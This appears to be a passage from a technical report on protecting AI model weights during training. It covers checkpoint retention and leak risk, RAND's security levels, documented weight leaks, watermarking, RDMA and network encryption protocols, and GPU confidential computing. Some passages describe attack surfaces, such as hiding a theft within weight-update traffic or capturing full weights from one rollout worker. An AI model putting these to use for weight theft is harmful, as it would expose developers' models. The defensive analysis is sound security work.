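Early systems passed the weights through shared storage. According to *Laminar* (2025), this was practical when models were only megabytes in size. For a 32-billion-parameter model, preparing one 4 GB slice took about 8 seconds, and sending it to or from storage took another 10 to 20. Laminar instead keeps the current weights in the host memory of the rollout machines and distributes them by RDMA.

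Newer systems often write weights directly from GPU to GPU. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports sending a 1-trillion-parameter model, the same size as the example, from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in 1.3 seconds with one-sided RDMA writes. *LlamaRL* (2025) reports updates of several terabytes in about 2 seconds across up to thousands of GPUs. Direct transfers leave fewer copies in files and host memory, but they bypass the operating system's logs.

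The network is no longer the slowest part of a weight update. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a run that sent about 260 GB of weights to six inference engines after every step. Each update took 15 to 18 seconds, but moving the data took only about 0.7 seconds per receiving server. Most of the rest was spent gathering, converting and loading the weights.

All this legitimate traffic could hide a theft. Suppose the example model has 16 complete sets of rollout workers and the trainer updates them every ten minutes. Each update sends 32 TB, which adds up to 4.6 PB a day. A thief who copied the weights once would add 0.04% to that day's traffic, so the operator would have to look for unusual destinations instead of unusual volume.

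Many frameworks also send every worker the full model, even though each worker needs only part of it. The trainer and the workers usually split the model differently, and *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) explains that frameworks send the full model to avoid the difficult task of working out which weights each worker needs. An attacker who controls one worker could then capture all the weights instead of a slice.

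WeightBridge works out the match automatically and sends each worker only its part. Jiang and colleagues built it for speed after finding that GPUs in one production job spent up to 27% of the run time waiting for weights. In tests on models with 16 billion to over 1 trillion parameters, it cut the average waiting time by a factor of up to 42. Sending each worker fewer weights would also limit what an attacker could take from a single worker, although the researchers did not test this.

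Some rollout workers join the cluster only temporarily. *RLBoost* (2025) uses preemptible cloud machines, which are cheaper because the provider can take them back at short notice. Each new machine fetches the latest weights as soon as it joins. Admitting a machine therefore means giving it the model, and a list of copies can be out of date within minutes.

### How many checkpoints to keep

If the example run saves a full checkpoint every 30 minutes for 90 days, it produces 4,320 checkpoints, or about 60 PB. Few operators would keep them all. An operator that keeps only the latest ten for restarts, plus one from each day in case a problem appears later, would end the run with 100 checkpoints, or 1.4 PB.

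The operator could save more space by removing the optimizer state from older checkpoints. With ten full checkpoints and 90 that contain only the working weights, the total falls to 320 TB. This cuts the storage bill but does not protect against theft, because all 100 checkpoints still contain a model that a thief could run.

Older checkpoints are usually less valuable because the model improves during training, but the last few weeks of a run may produce dozens that are almost as capable as the final one. An operator should therefore protect these late checkpoints like the finished model, even if no one plans to release them.

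### Whether more copies mean more risk

If each of *n* copies has the same probability *p* of leaking, and the leaks are independent, the probability that at least one leaks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100, the result is 9.5%. For all 4,320 checkpoints, it is 98.7%.

These figures greatly overstate the danger of keeping many files in one place. If one account can read all 100 checkpoints, an attacker trying to steal its password will get either all of them or none, so the risk is close to the 0.1% for a single copy. Each separately controlled location gives an attacker another chance, so the operator should count locations before counting files.

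| Arrangement | Chance that at least one copy leaks |
|---|---|
| 100 files behind one credential, 0.1% risk for the credential | 0.1% |
| Five independent locations, 0.1% each | 0.5% |
| 100 independent locations, 0.1% each | 9.5% |
| Nine independent locations at 0.1% and one at 5% | 5.9% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. One poorly protected location, such as a forgotten test server, accounts for most of the risk. Removing it would reduce the total from 5.9% to 0.9%, while deleting half the files in a well-protected directory would change almost nothing.

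Locations can also share a weakness. Suppose ten locations each have a 0.1% risk of their own, and one administrator's account, with a 1% risk, can open them all. The combined risk is 2.0%, and half of it comes from that account. Putting every copy behind a single credential is also risky because an attacker who steals it could delete the backup along with the original. A backup needs separate control to survive this, which means the operator has to accept and protect an extra location.

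The percentages here are assumptions, not measured rates, and they need a time period. If 0.1% is the risk over a year, a copy kept for one day has a risk of about 0.0003%. Deleting copies promptly therefore reduces risk most in the weaker locations.

### Documented leaks

Few leaks of leading models are publicly known. RAND's 2024 study counts one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

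Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and copies appeared on the internet about a week later. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks apparently began with copies the developer had deliberately sent outside the company, so even the strongest protection on the developer's own storage would not have prevented them. This supports counting the separately controlled locations that hold copies.

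The exposure of the Microsoft storage account described earlier is not a known theft of a leading model's weights. RAND's examples of stolen extra copies also involve data other than model weights. In one, a thief took a US Department of Veterans Affairs laptop with records on 17.5 million people. In another, attackers reached backups of Uber's user data in a less secure environment outside its production systems.

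An intruder who copies checkpoints from a training cluster is therefore still hypothetical in these examples. The thefts that Brown and colleagues analyze are also hypothetical, calculated from assumed traffic and detection rates. The shortage of public cases is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

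### RAND's recommendations

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. One is to find an additional, less secure copy, such as a known backup that no one has protected properly or a forgotten training checkpoint. RAND points out that an attacker who finds such a copy can bypass an otherwise comprehensive defence.

The study describes five security levels, each aimed at a more capable attacker. Its rules on copies and storage become stricter at each level.

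| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rules on copies and storage |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Keep weights on company systems, log access, encrypt where practical |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Keep weights on servers, never on laptops; prevent untracked copies or search for them regularly |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Use a few central locations; let no more than 20 people make copies |
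| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in ordinary operations | Isolate the storage; limit outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Keep weights on a completely isolated network, except in production |

SL3 is the first level designed to stop insiders, and it would change the way many research teams work. Employees could no longer copy the weights for convenience, and each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts said that weights could not be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

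Approving every copy is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the trainer may send out full sets of weights many times a day. An operator could instead approve a fixed group of trainers and rollout workers as one location and stop weights from leaving it. Preemptible cloud machines would be hard to include in that group. RAND's SL3 rules bar third-party services from accessing the weights and prohibit other organizations from sharing the machines that store them.

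At SL4, the limit on outgoing data applies to the whole protected site. RAND suggests 5% of the size of the weights per year as an example. For the example model stored at four bits per parameter, that allows 25 GB a year, or about 800 bytes a second. Traffic inside the site could continue at full speed, but sending out a single 14 TB checkpoint would take 560 years. The operator would need a separately approved way to move backups off-site. Experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits work and whether legitimate users could tolerate them.

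RAND also said in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet achievable. Later work has tried to make it more concrete. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is the first revision of a standard based on that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities with strict internal partitions and data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. That design protects trained models in use, but a training cluster has to protect new checkpoints, which it creates throughout the run and sends to several systems.

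In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend the levels to the techniques behind a model. They argue that weights are easier to protect because a developer can keep them on central servers, whereas techniques also exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. That advantage disappears if the developer loses track of its checkpoints.

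### Inventories, expiry and deletion

A separate RAND list of security controls recommends a central inventory of production models. That is too narrow for a training cluster, because it could leave out intermediate checkpoints, evaluation copies and researchers' experiments. The list also recommends regular backups and includes model theft among the threats they reduce. Backups help an operator recover lost or damaged weights, but they also give a thief another copy to steal.

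A more useful inventory would list every complete set of weights and record where it is, which accounts can read it, who is responsible for it, what it came from and when it should expire. The software that saves or copies a checkpoint should create the entry automatically, since researchers may forget.

The operator also needs to search for copies that were never recorded in the inventory. Searching for very large files can miss them. If each of the 8,192 GPUs writes its own part, the example checkpoint is split into files of about 1.7 GB, which would look ordinary on a research cluster. Comparing hashes, short values calculated from a file's contents, finds exact copies but misses compressed and fine-tuned versions. The operator should therefore also search for the file formats and layer names that training software uses.

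Expiry dates work only if every copy is deleted. Suppose the example cluster follows the schedule of keeping ten recent checkpoints and one per day, but its storage system keeps nightly snapshots for 30 days. Each snapshot preserves the ten recent checkpoints, nine of which the schedule will soon delete. After a month, the snapshots hold 270 checkpoints (3.8 PB) that the operator thinks are gone, more than twice what the schedule is supposed to keep over the whole run.

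Object stores can have the same problem. Keeping old versions protects against ransomware, but it also leaves a deleted checkpoint available to anyone who has permission to read those versions. The operator can set a separate, short expiry for old versions and prevent the training job from changing it. The operator can also exclude from backup the frequent saves that are useful only for a restart, which leaves no backup copies of them to clean up.

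Deleting a checkpoint from a flash drive or a backup may leave recoverable data. RAND cites several companies that disposed of hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. If the operator has encrypted each checkpoint with a separate key, destroying every copy of a checkpoint's key makes that checkpoint's remaining data unreadable.

### Forensic watermarks

If weights leak despite these controls, a watermark may show which copy they came from. Brown and colleagues tested a method that hides a 128-bit message in the weights to record the time and the data centre or server. They spread the message over randomly chosen weights in one layer, changing each slightly. Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on an A100 GPU.

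The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, or pieces of text. Fewer than 3% of the hidden bits changed, and an error-correcting code recovered the full message. The margin may be thin, because a code of the size they used can reliably correct only about 1.4% of its bits. The test was also mild compared with what a thief might do. In their compression experiments, the researchers retrained one model on 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in this test. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

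Each copy needs a different mark to identify its location. An operator could add one whenever an approved system exports weights for evaluation, fine-tuning or a partner. Marking would change a copy's hash, so the inventory would have to record a hash for each marked copy. A copy stolen before marking, such as a checkpoint taken directly from the parallel file system, would have no mark to identify its location.

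The owner also has to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark. This is possible if a thief posts them online, as happened with LLaMA, but the owner may never get them if a state or company runs the stolen model privately.

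## Encrypting traffic between servers at full speed

Checkpoint saves and weight updates cross the network unencrypted by default, so an attacker inside the network can copy the weights from a cable or a switch without opening a file. Encryption can prevent this if it keeps up with 50 GB/s on every port.

### How AES-GCM protects one packet

AES-GCM is the usual method for encrypting network traffic at high speed. It hides a packet's contents and detects changes to them. The sender and receiver share a secret key of 128 or 256 bits. For each packet, the sender also needs a nonce, a 96-bit number that it must never use twice with the same key.

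AES turns a 16-byte block into another 16-byte block that looks random to anyone without the key. In AES-GCM, the sender applies AES to the nonce and a block number, then combines the result with 16 bytes of data by XOR, which flips each data bit where the other bit is 1. For data block *i*:

ciphertext(*i*) = data(*i*) XOR AES(key, nonce, *i* + 1)

The receiver repeats the XOR to recover the data. A packet with 4,096 bytes of data has 256 blocks, and hardware can process many of them at once because no block depends on another.

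The sender then calculates a 16-byte tag from the ciphertext, the key and the nonce. The tag can also cover headers that must stay readable, called associated data. Bittau describes this general approach in a draft design for encrypted TCP, where a single key both encrypts the data and produces the tag. The receiver recalculates the tag and drops the packet if the two differ. An attacker who changes a packet can recalculate RDMA's ordinary checksum, but would need the key to recalculate the tag.

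Nonces can be public, but using one twice with the same key is dangerous. An attacker can XOR the two packets' ciphertexts to cancel out the AES results, leaving the XOR of the packets' data. An attacker who knows one packet's contents can then read the other. A repeated nonce can also reveal enough about the tag calculation to let the attacker forge packets.

### How quickly a packet counter runs out

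The simplest way to avoid repeating a nonce is to count packets. MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links, originally built each nonce from a 32-bit packet counter and an identifier for the sender. A 400 Gb/s port sends about 12.2 million packets a second if each carries 4,096 bytes of data. The counter has about 4.3 billion values, so it runs out in just under six minutes. At 800 Gb/s, it runs out in just under three minutes.

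Small packets use up the counter much faster. A 400 Gb/s port can send about 595 million of the smallest Ethernet packets a second, which would exhaust the counter in about seven seconds.

The devices at both ends of the link have to switch to a new key before the counter runs out. The example cluster's 8,192 server links would together need about 23 new keys a second in each direction, and a delay in replacing a key would stop traffic on that link. MACsec therefore gained a 64-bit counter, which would last about 48,000 years with 4,096-byte packets. Each packet carries only the lower 32 bits, and the receiver works out the rest from the packets it has already received.

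RDMA's own sequence number is too short to serve as a nonce. Taranov (2021) points out in slides on *sRDMA* that an adapter sending 200 million packets a second would repeat the 24-bit number after about 80 milliseconds. With 4,096-byte packets, the example port would repeat it after 1.4 seconds.

### Why encryption moves into the network card

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that one core of a recent Intel server processor can encrypt about 13.9 GB/s with 256-bit AES-GCM. At that speed, a 400 Gb/s port needs about 3.6 cores to encrypt outgoing data and another 3.6 to decrypt incoming data.

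| Traffic | Cores in each direction | Cores in both directions |
|---|---|---|
| One 400 Gb/s port | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| One 800 Gb/s port | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| One server with eight 400 Gb/s ports | 29 | 58 |
| All 1,024 servers in the example | 29,500 | 58,900 |

These figures cover only the AES-GCM calculation. The processor would also have to move the data, which would defeat the purpose of GPUDirect.

One-sided RDMA also gives software on the receiving server no signal for when to decrypt the data or check its tag. Taranov notes that encryption in the application does not protect against replay, in which an attacker records a valid packet and sends it again. An adapter can reject a replayed packet before it changes memory.

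Encrypting storage traffic takes far less processing. If 72 servers share the Rubin design's 400 GB/s of storage bandwidth equally, each gets about 5.6 GB/s, which would take about 0.4 of a core to encrypt. An operator could therefore encrypt checkpoint traffic in software even if traffic on the compute network is too fast to encrypt that way.

### Five ways to encrypt the traffic

The main protocols differ in which parts of a packet they hide and how far the protection extends.

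| Protocol | What it encrypts | Where decryption takes place | Keys and counters | Bytes added | Use with RDMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Everything after the Ethernet addresses | Next switch or server | One set per link and direction | 24 or 32 per packet | RoCE, without changes |
| IPsec, in transport mode | Everything after the IP header | Receiving server | Usually one set per pair of addresses and direction | 34 to 37 per packet | RoCE v2, with a suitable adapter |
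| PSP | Everything after the PSP header, except headers the sender leaves readable | Receiving network card | One device key for receiving, one key per connection for sending | 40 per packet | Possible, but Linux supports only TCP |
| TLS 1.3 | The contents of a TCP connection | Application, operating system or card | A key and counter per connection and direction | 22 per record of up to 16 KB | No |
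| Ultra Ethernet security | The transport header and data | Receiving adapter | Shared by a group of adapters | Roughly 30 per packet | Only with Ultra Ethernet's own transport |

The extra bytes slow large transfers only slightly. PSP's 40 bytes add about 1% to a packet that carries 4,096 bytes of data, so the example model's weights would take about 0.4 seconds longer to cross the network. For a 64-byte message, however, the extra bytes amount to more than half the data.

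**MACsec** encrypts almost the entire packet on a cable, including IP addresses and memory keys. Each switch decrypts the packet, reads its destination and encrypts it again for the next link, so a packet that crosses the example cluster's spine is readable inside three switches. MACsec therefore protects against an attacker who taps a cable, but not one who controls a switch. It is most useful for links that leave the operator's building.

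**IPsec** protects a packet all the way to the receiving server, so switches can read its IP header but not the RDMA request inside. Its packet counter also had 32 bits originally and has a 64-bit extension. According to Taranov, Mellanox's ConnectX-6 Dx adapter offered IPsec for RoCE by August 2020. IPsec does not stop the local injection that NeVerMore demonstrated.

**TLS**, the protocol that secures websites, encrypts data before TCP divides it into packets. Some network cards can handle the encryption, although the processor may have to take over when packets arrive out of order. TLS cannot protect RDMA requests, but it can protect NVMe over TCP, which connects remote flash drives without RDMA. NVMe over TCP with TLS is practical for checkpoints if the operator can accept slower storage and more work for the processor.

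Gao, Ma and colleagues (2024) adapt TLS to newer data centre protocols that send separate messages instead of one continuous stream. Their design, SMT, numbers the records within each message and can use the TLS hardware in existing network cards. SMT is for remote procedure calls, in which one program sends another a request to do some work, so it does not replace one-sided RDMA.

**Ultra Ethernet** is an industry specification for high-performance Ethernet, first published in 2025. It defines a new transport protocol that can carry RDMA operations and has an optional security layer. Adapters that work together form a secure domain, and each derives its working keys from the domain's key. This resembles PSP, but with a different packet format and key management. The security layer does not protect RoCE traffic, so an operator would need adapters that support the new transport. Because the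 adapters share a domain key, an attacker who extracted it from one of them might be able to read all of the domain's traffic.

### How PSP avoids a table of keys

An adapter that stores a separate key for every incoming connection may run out of on-chip memory. A million 256-bit keys occupy 32 MB, but a ConnectX-6 has only about 2 MB. If the adapter had to fetch a key from host memory before decrypting a packet, other packets might arrive faster than it could handle them.

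Google designed PSP to avoid this. The receiving card holds one secret device key and calculates a connection's key from it whenever a packet arrives:

1. The receiving card chooses a 32-bit number for the connection, the Security Parameters Index (SPI), and derives a key from the device key and the SPI.
2. The receiver sends the SPI and the derived key to the other machine over a connection that is already secure, such as TLS.
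3. The sender encrypts each packet with the derived key and puts the SPI in the packet's header.
4. The receiving card reads the SPI, derives the same key again and decrypts the packet.

An attacker can read the SPI but cannot derive the key without the device key. Docs.rs' *psp_security 0.3.1*, which documents a Rust implementation of PSP, shows the SPI in the second four bytes of the header. The PSP header is normally 16 bytes, and the tag adds another 16. PSP also puts a new eight-byte UDP header in front, bringing the total to 40 bytes.

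The sender still has to store a key for each connection. The Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* explains that this is less of a problem because a short delay before sending is unlikely to make the network card drop packets. Software can also supply the key along with each packet.

A training adapter may gain little from this design, because the receiving keys for the 192 connections of the 1,024-GPU job described earlier would occupy only 6 KB. PSP's saving matters more on a storage server or a shared cloud machine with very many connections.

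The card generates a new device key periodically, usually once a day, and keeps the previous one so that existing connections keep working. According to the documentation, applications should reconnect before the next rotation. With daily rotation, a connection can last between one and two days, depending on when it started. A 90-day training run would have to renew its connections many times, and one server that failed to reconnect could hold up all the others.

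The device key must never leave the card. According to the documentation, if a card lets the host choose an SPI, the driver should replace both stored device keys at startup. Otherwise, the new operating system might receive a key that the previous one had already received. This precaution is useful on rented servers.

Linux supports PSP only for TCP and only on network cards with PSP hardware. PSP has no standard way to exchange keys. If a TCP connection starts unencrypted and then switches to PSP, an attacker on the path may be able to shift the TCP sequence numbers and remove the beginning of the encrypted data. The documentation suggests that applications guard against this by sending a special message to mark where PSP starts.

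### InfiniBand still has no native encryption

The published InfiniBand protocol has no standard format for encrypted data packets, and NVIDIA does not appear to sell encryption for native InfiniBand traffic between servers. IPsec over RDMA works only on RoCE, according to Taranov's 2021 comparison. MACsec does not apply either, because InfiniBand links do not carry Ethernet frames. An adapter that supports both InfiniBand and Ethernet may offer encryption only in Ethernet mode, which can make product descriptions confusing.

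Researchers have proposed remedies for two decades. Taranov reports that Lee and colleagues suggested in 2005 replacing InfiniBand's 32-bit checksum with an authentication code of the same length. This would have kept packets the same size, but 32 bits is short by current standards. As with memory keys, an attacker could try every value in under a minute if the receiver kept accepting attempts. The code also would not encrypt the data.

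An operator with an InfiniBand cluster therefore has to protect its cables and switches physically, or encrypt data before passing it to RDMA. Encrypting in the application is practical for checkpoints, which the CPU often handles anyway, but much less practical for the gradients that GPUs exchange at every training step. Operators who require encryption on the compute network should consider this limitation before choosing InfiniBand.

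### sRDMA

sRDMA, the encrypted form of RDMA from 2020, would work on both native InfiniBand and RoCE. It adds a secure type of queue pair, for which the application supplies a key and chooses a level of protection. The lowest level authenticates only the packet's headers, the next authenticates the whole packet, and the highest also encrypts the data. At this level, the headers stay readable but the tag covers them.

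sRDMA extends the 24-bit sequence number to 64 bits to prevent nonces from repeating. As in MACsec's extension, the packet carries only the lower bits and the receiver works out the rest. sRDMA marks secure packets using three reserved bits in the InfiniBand header, so unmodified switches can forward them.

Taranov compares the memory and header space that IPsec and sRDMA need with 128-bit keys. The last two columns apply his figures to one million connections.

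| Method | Header | Memory for keys | Memory for counters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPsec | 32 bytes | 16 MB | 16 MB |
| sRDMA | 16 bytes | 16 MB | 10 MB |
| sRDMA with a shared domain key | 16 bytes | 16 bytes | 10 MB |

In the last row, the adapter stores one key for each protection domain. It derives each connection's key from the domain key, the two adapters' addresses and the two queue pair numbers. This saves memory much as PSP does, but the adapter must still keep a counter for each connection.

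Because sRDMA ties keys to queue pairs, it should also block the injection that IPsec allows. The attacker's queue pair would not have the victim's key, so the receiver would reject its packets. This protection would fail if the attacker obtained the key, as someone with root access to the victim's server might.

*sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) implements its protocol on a Broadcom Stingray PS225, a network card with eight Arm processor cores and encryption hardware. It reports that the protocol reached line rate and added less than 9% to the delay. But the card's ports run at 25 Gb/s, a sixteenth of the example cluster's 400 Gb/s, so the result shows that the protocol is workable but not that a card could run it at the cluster's speed.

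### RoCE BALBOA

The BALBOA card can also encrypt RDMA traffic. In the version that Heer and colleagues presented in July 2026, encryption takes 11 clock cycles, or 44 nanoseconds, and does not reduce the card's 100 Gb/s throughput. The encryption circuits use about 5% of the chip's main logic resources.

BALBOA's encryption uses AES in counter mode, the encryption half of AES-GCM, without the authentication tag that would reveal tampering. An attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data, and RDMA's ordinary checksum does not prevent this. An attacker who knew a weight's position in a packet could change its sign without being able to read it. A full AES-GCM version would need extra circuits to compute and check the tags.

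BALBOA builds each nonce from the queue pair number and a packet counter. Because adapters may reuse queue pair numbers after a restart, a design like this needs a new key for each connection. By default, BALBOA encrypts only the data, so the memory keys in the headers stay readable. Heer and colleagues say the encryption could move to a later stage and cover the headers too.

The 2025 preprint of the same work used a weaker mode of AES called ECB, which turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext, so an attacker can recognize repeated data such as long runs of zeros. The 2026 figures are more reliable because the preprint gives the delay as ten clock cycles, or 25 nanoseconds, but ten cycles at the card's stated speed of 250 MHz take 40 nanoseconds.

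In both versions, the card was far faster than encryption on all 16 cores of an AMD server processor, but the comparison exaggerates the hardware's advantage. In the preprint, Heer and colleagues say that part of the gap came from how the processor waited for each transfer, and that the processor reached about 3,600 MB/s with transfers of around a gigabyte. That is only 225 MB/s per core, about a sixtieth of what Asad and Grunseid measured on one core of a newer processor. The two tests also used different AES modes, but such a large difference suggests that the encryption itself was not the main limit.

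### Encrypting in the switch

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* tested encryption in a programmable Tofino switch, so that the operator would not need special adapters. Because Tofino has no encryption hardware, the researchers stored parts of the AES calculation in the switch's lookup tables and sent each packet through the switch ten times for every 16 bytes of data.

The prototype reached 1.9 Gb/s at best, with 128 bytes of data per packet. At that speed, the example model's weights would take about 2.3 hours to cross the network instead of 40 seconds. With 256 bytes per packet, the switch lost 18% of packets even at 0.03 Gb/s. A full 4,096-byte packet would have to pass through the switch 2,560 times.

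These results do not support using the design in a training cluster, although *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* describes it as viable for production. The prototype also uses ECB, does not protect against altered or replayed packets, and leaves data unencrypted between the sending server and the switch.

### Results from commercial hardware

NVIDIA advertises hardware encryption on its 400 Gb/s and 800 Gb/s adapters. Independent test results for encrypted RDMA at these speeds are hard to find, and results from slower cards vary widely. On the older BlueField-2, one test of IPsec-encrypted RoCE traffic reached nearly 86 Gb/s, while another test of an IPsec connection reached only about 16 Gb/s.

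Heer and colleagues tried to include a BlueField-3 in their comparison but could not get its IPsec encryption to work. The documented method required a modified version of the strongSwan program, which they could not build. They also found no documented way to encrypt individual RDMA connections on the card. An operator therefore cannot assume the feature is ready to use, although these problems do not prove that the hardware is slow.

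A post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, describes similar trouble. The user followed NVIDIA's instructions and found that RDMA became much slower with IPsec rules in place. Packet captures on the card's processor also still contained readable RDMA messages. The captures may have recorded the packets before encryption or after decryption, so readable data may not have left the card. A configuration mistake could also have caused both problems.

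Evidence on PSP is also scarce. Li (2024) notes in *Implementation and Performance Evaluation of PSP Protocol* that the protocol had received little thorough analysis in real applications. Asad and Grunseid's 2026 tests of confidential computing do not cover RDMA between servers.

An operator should therefore test the exact adapters, firmware and protocol it plans to use. The test should send RDMA traffic in both directions at once, with as many connections as a training job needs and with both small and large packets. A separate traffic capture on the cable or from the switch can confirm that the data is encrypted. If encryption reduces a port from 400 to 300 Gb/s, communication in the earlier ten-second training step takes about 2.7 seconds instead of two. This makes the step 7% longer, unless the GPUs can compute during the transfer.

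### What encryption leaves exposed

An attacker who cannot decrypt packets can still measure their size and timing. Training produces regular bursts as GPUs exchange gradients, and a 14 TB checkpoint save produces a much longer one. With IPsec or PSP, the attacker can also read the IP addresses and work out which servers belong to the same job. MACsec hides the addresses from someone tapping the cable, but not from someone who controls a switch. Sending dummy traffic at a constant rate would hide these patterns, but it would use bandwidth that training needs.

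Encryption also does not stop an attacker in the network from dropping or delaying packets. Switches mark congestion in the IP header, so neither IPsec nor PSP can prevent changes to those bits. An attacker could therefore mark packets falsely to slow the sending adapter, with much the same effect as NeVerMore's forged notices. MACsec would stop this on a cable, but it usually leaves pause frames unprotected.

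A compromised server is a larger gap. An attacker with root access can read weights in host memory before the adapter encrypts them, and the adapter will encrypt stolen data just as it encrypts training traffic. An attacker could also avoid having to break AES by compromising the manager that distributes the keys and obtaining a copy of them.

Encryption can also hide the headers that Bedrock needs for its log. PSP lets the sender leave some headers readable while the tag still protects them from changes. A switch could then log the requests. It could not rewrite the destination queue pair number as Bedrock does, because the receiver would reject the altered packet.

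### Adding gradients that the switch cannot read

End-to-end encryption conflicts with SHARP, which adds numbers inside network switches. If a switch adds two numbers encrypted with AES-GCM, the result is not the encryption of their sum. The addition would also change the data that the authentication tag protects.

The simplest way to allow encryption is to turn off aggregation in the switches and have the GPUs add the gradients, but the GPUs then have to send more data. Suppose each GPU has 1 GB of gradients to combine with the others'. With aggregation in the switches, it sends about 1 GB, which takes 20 milliseconds at 50 GB/s. In a ring exchange, a common alternative, each GPU passes partial sums to its neighbour and sends nearly 2 GB, which takes about 40 milliseconds.

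The operator could instead give the switches the keys. Honda (2025), in slides on an encrypted transport called SDP, says that devices in the network could change encrypted messages if they shared the keys. Encrypting each link separately would also let a switch read and add up the gradients before forwarding the result. Both methods protect data on the cables but leave the gradients readable to anyone who controls the switch.

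A third possibility is to mask the numbers so that the switch can still add them. Suppose three servers have the values 5, 7 and 9, and add secret random masks of 40, 11 and 62. The switch receives 45, 18 and 71, and returns their total, 134. The servers have the total of the masks, 113, and subtract it to get the correct sum, 21. They would need new masks for every exchange and would have to convert gradients into a number format that adds without rounding errors. The masks would hide individual gradients from the switch, but a compromised switch could still return a false total, so the servers would need another way to check the result.

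## Encrypting NVLink and PCIe with confidential computing

Network encryption begins at the adapter, so an attacker with root on a server can still read weights in host or GPU memory. Confidential computing is designed to prevent whoever runs the server from reading them. The processor and the GPU keep the customer's data in protected memory and encrypt it on the links between chips.

### What is inside the boundary

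The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts this machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and hypervisor never hold. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists TDX as the required feature on Intel processors and SEV on AMD processors. For AMD, it also recommends SEV-SNP, an extension that guards memory against tampering.

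In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region. A firewall on its PCIe connection stops the host from reading that region and blocks access to most of the GPU's control registers. Data inside the region is unencrypted, so the GPU can compute on it at full speed.

This arrangement shuts out the host's root user, the cloud provider's administrators and other customers, but not anyone inside the virtual machine. Malicious code in the training job can still read the weights, and so can an attacker who gains root in the virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) also notes that confidential computing does not protect availability, so an attacker who controls the host can still stop the run.

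### Checking the machine before sending it weights

A customer needs evidence that the protected machine is real before trusting it with a model. Attestation provides this as a signed statement of what is running. The processor signs a report on the software in the virtual machine, and the GPU signs one on its own firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues traced the GPU's part on an H100:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture and issues a certificate for it.
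2. At startup, the GPU derives a signing key from that secret and from measurements of its firmware.
3. The GPU produces a report with 64 records, each containing a hash of a component such as firmware or configuration, and signs it.
4. A program in the virtual machine checks the certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the records with the values NVIDIA publishes.

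If everything matches, the user can start using the GPU. A laboratory can withhold its weights until both reports pass. It still has to trust NVIDIA, which makes and certifies the GPU and publishes the values used for comparison.

The driver in the virtual machine and the GPU also agree on a master secret, from which they derive session keys. Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys on an H100. Thirty-two protect bulk copies, with separate keys for each direction, and the other 12 protect commands, fault reports and control messages. Each bulk-copy channel keeps a counter, so a replayed message fails its authentication check.

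### A transfer through the bounce buffer

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a bounce buffer in ordinary host memory. Suppose one GPU in the example cluster is saving its 1.7 GB share of a checkpoint:

1. A copy engine in the GPU reads the data from protected memory and encrypts it with AES-GCM.
2. The GPU writes the ciphertext over PCIe into the bounce buffer. Root on the host can read the buffer but does not have the key.
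3. NVIDIA's software in the virtual machine checks the authentication tag and decrypts the data into private memory.

Loading a checkpoint reverses these steps. When Asad and Grunseid traced an 8.25 GiB transfer, they found that the software decrypted it in pieces of about 517 KB. At that size, the 1.7 GB share would need about 3,300 pieces.

The CPU handles its share of the encryption on one core per GPU, which limits transfers to about 10 GB/s. Using more threads does not help. With 16 threads, the transfer speed to the GPU fell from 10.2 to 5.4 GB/s. Small transfers are much slower because each has a fixed setup time, and 4 KB copies reached only 0.13 GB/s.

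These speeds are high enough for saving checkpoints. The 1.7 GB would leave the GPU in about 0.17 seconds, and the storage network would take much longer to carry the whole checkpoint. The virtual machine must then encrypt the data again before sending it to storage, because the network adapter is outside the boundary.

### From Hopper to Vera Rubin

Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, was NVIDIA's first with confidential computing. Its early software supported only one GPU in each protected virtual machine. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA's release notes, this mode assigns eight GPUs and four NVSwitches to a single virtual machine.

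Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not traffic over NVLink. NVIDIA says it left out NVLink encryption to improve performance. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, and the switches belong to the protected machine, so root on the host should not be able to reconfigure them. But an attacker who tapped the links or compromised a switch could read the gradients and weights passing through.

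Blackwell, the next generation, has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, but the software arrived after the GPUs. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink did not appear in a confidential machine with eight GPUs and was told that support would come in a later release. The thread ends with confirmation that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 series of drivers. NVIDIA now lists NVLink encryption for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers.

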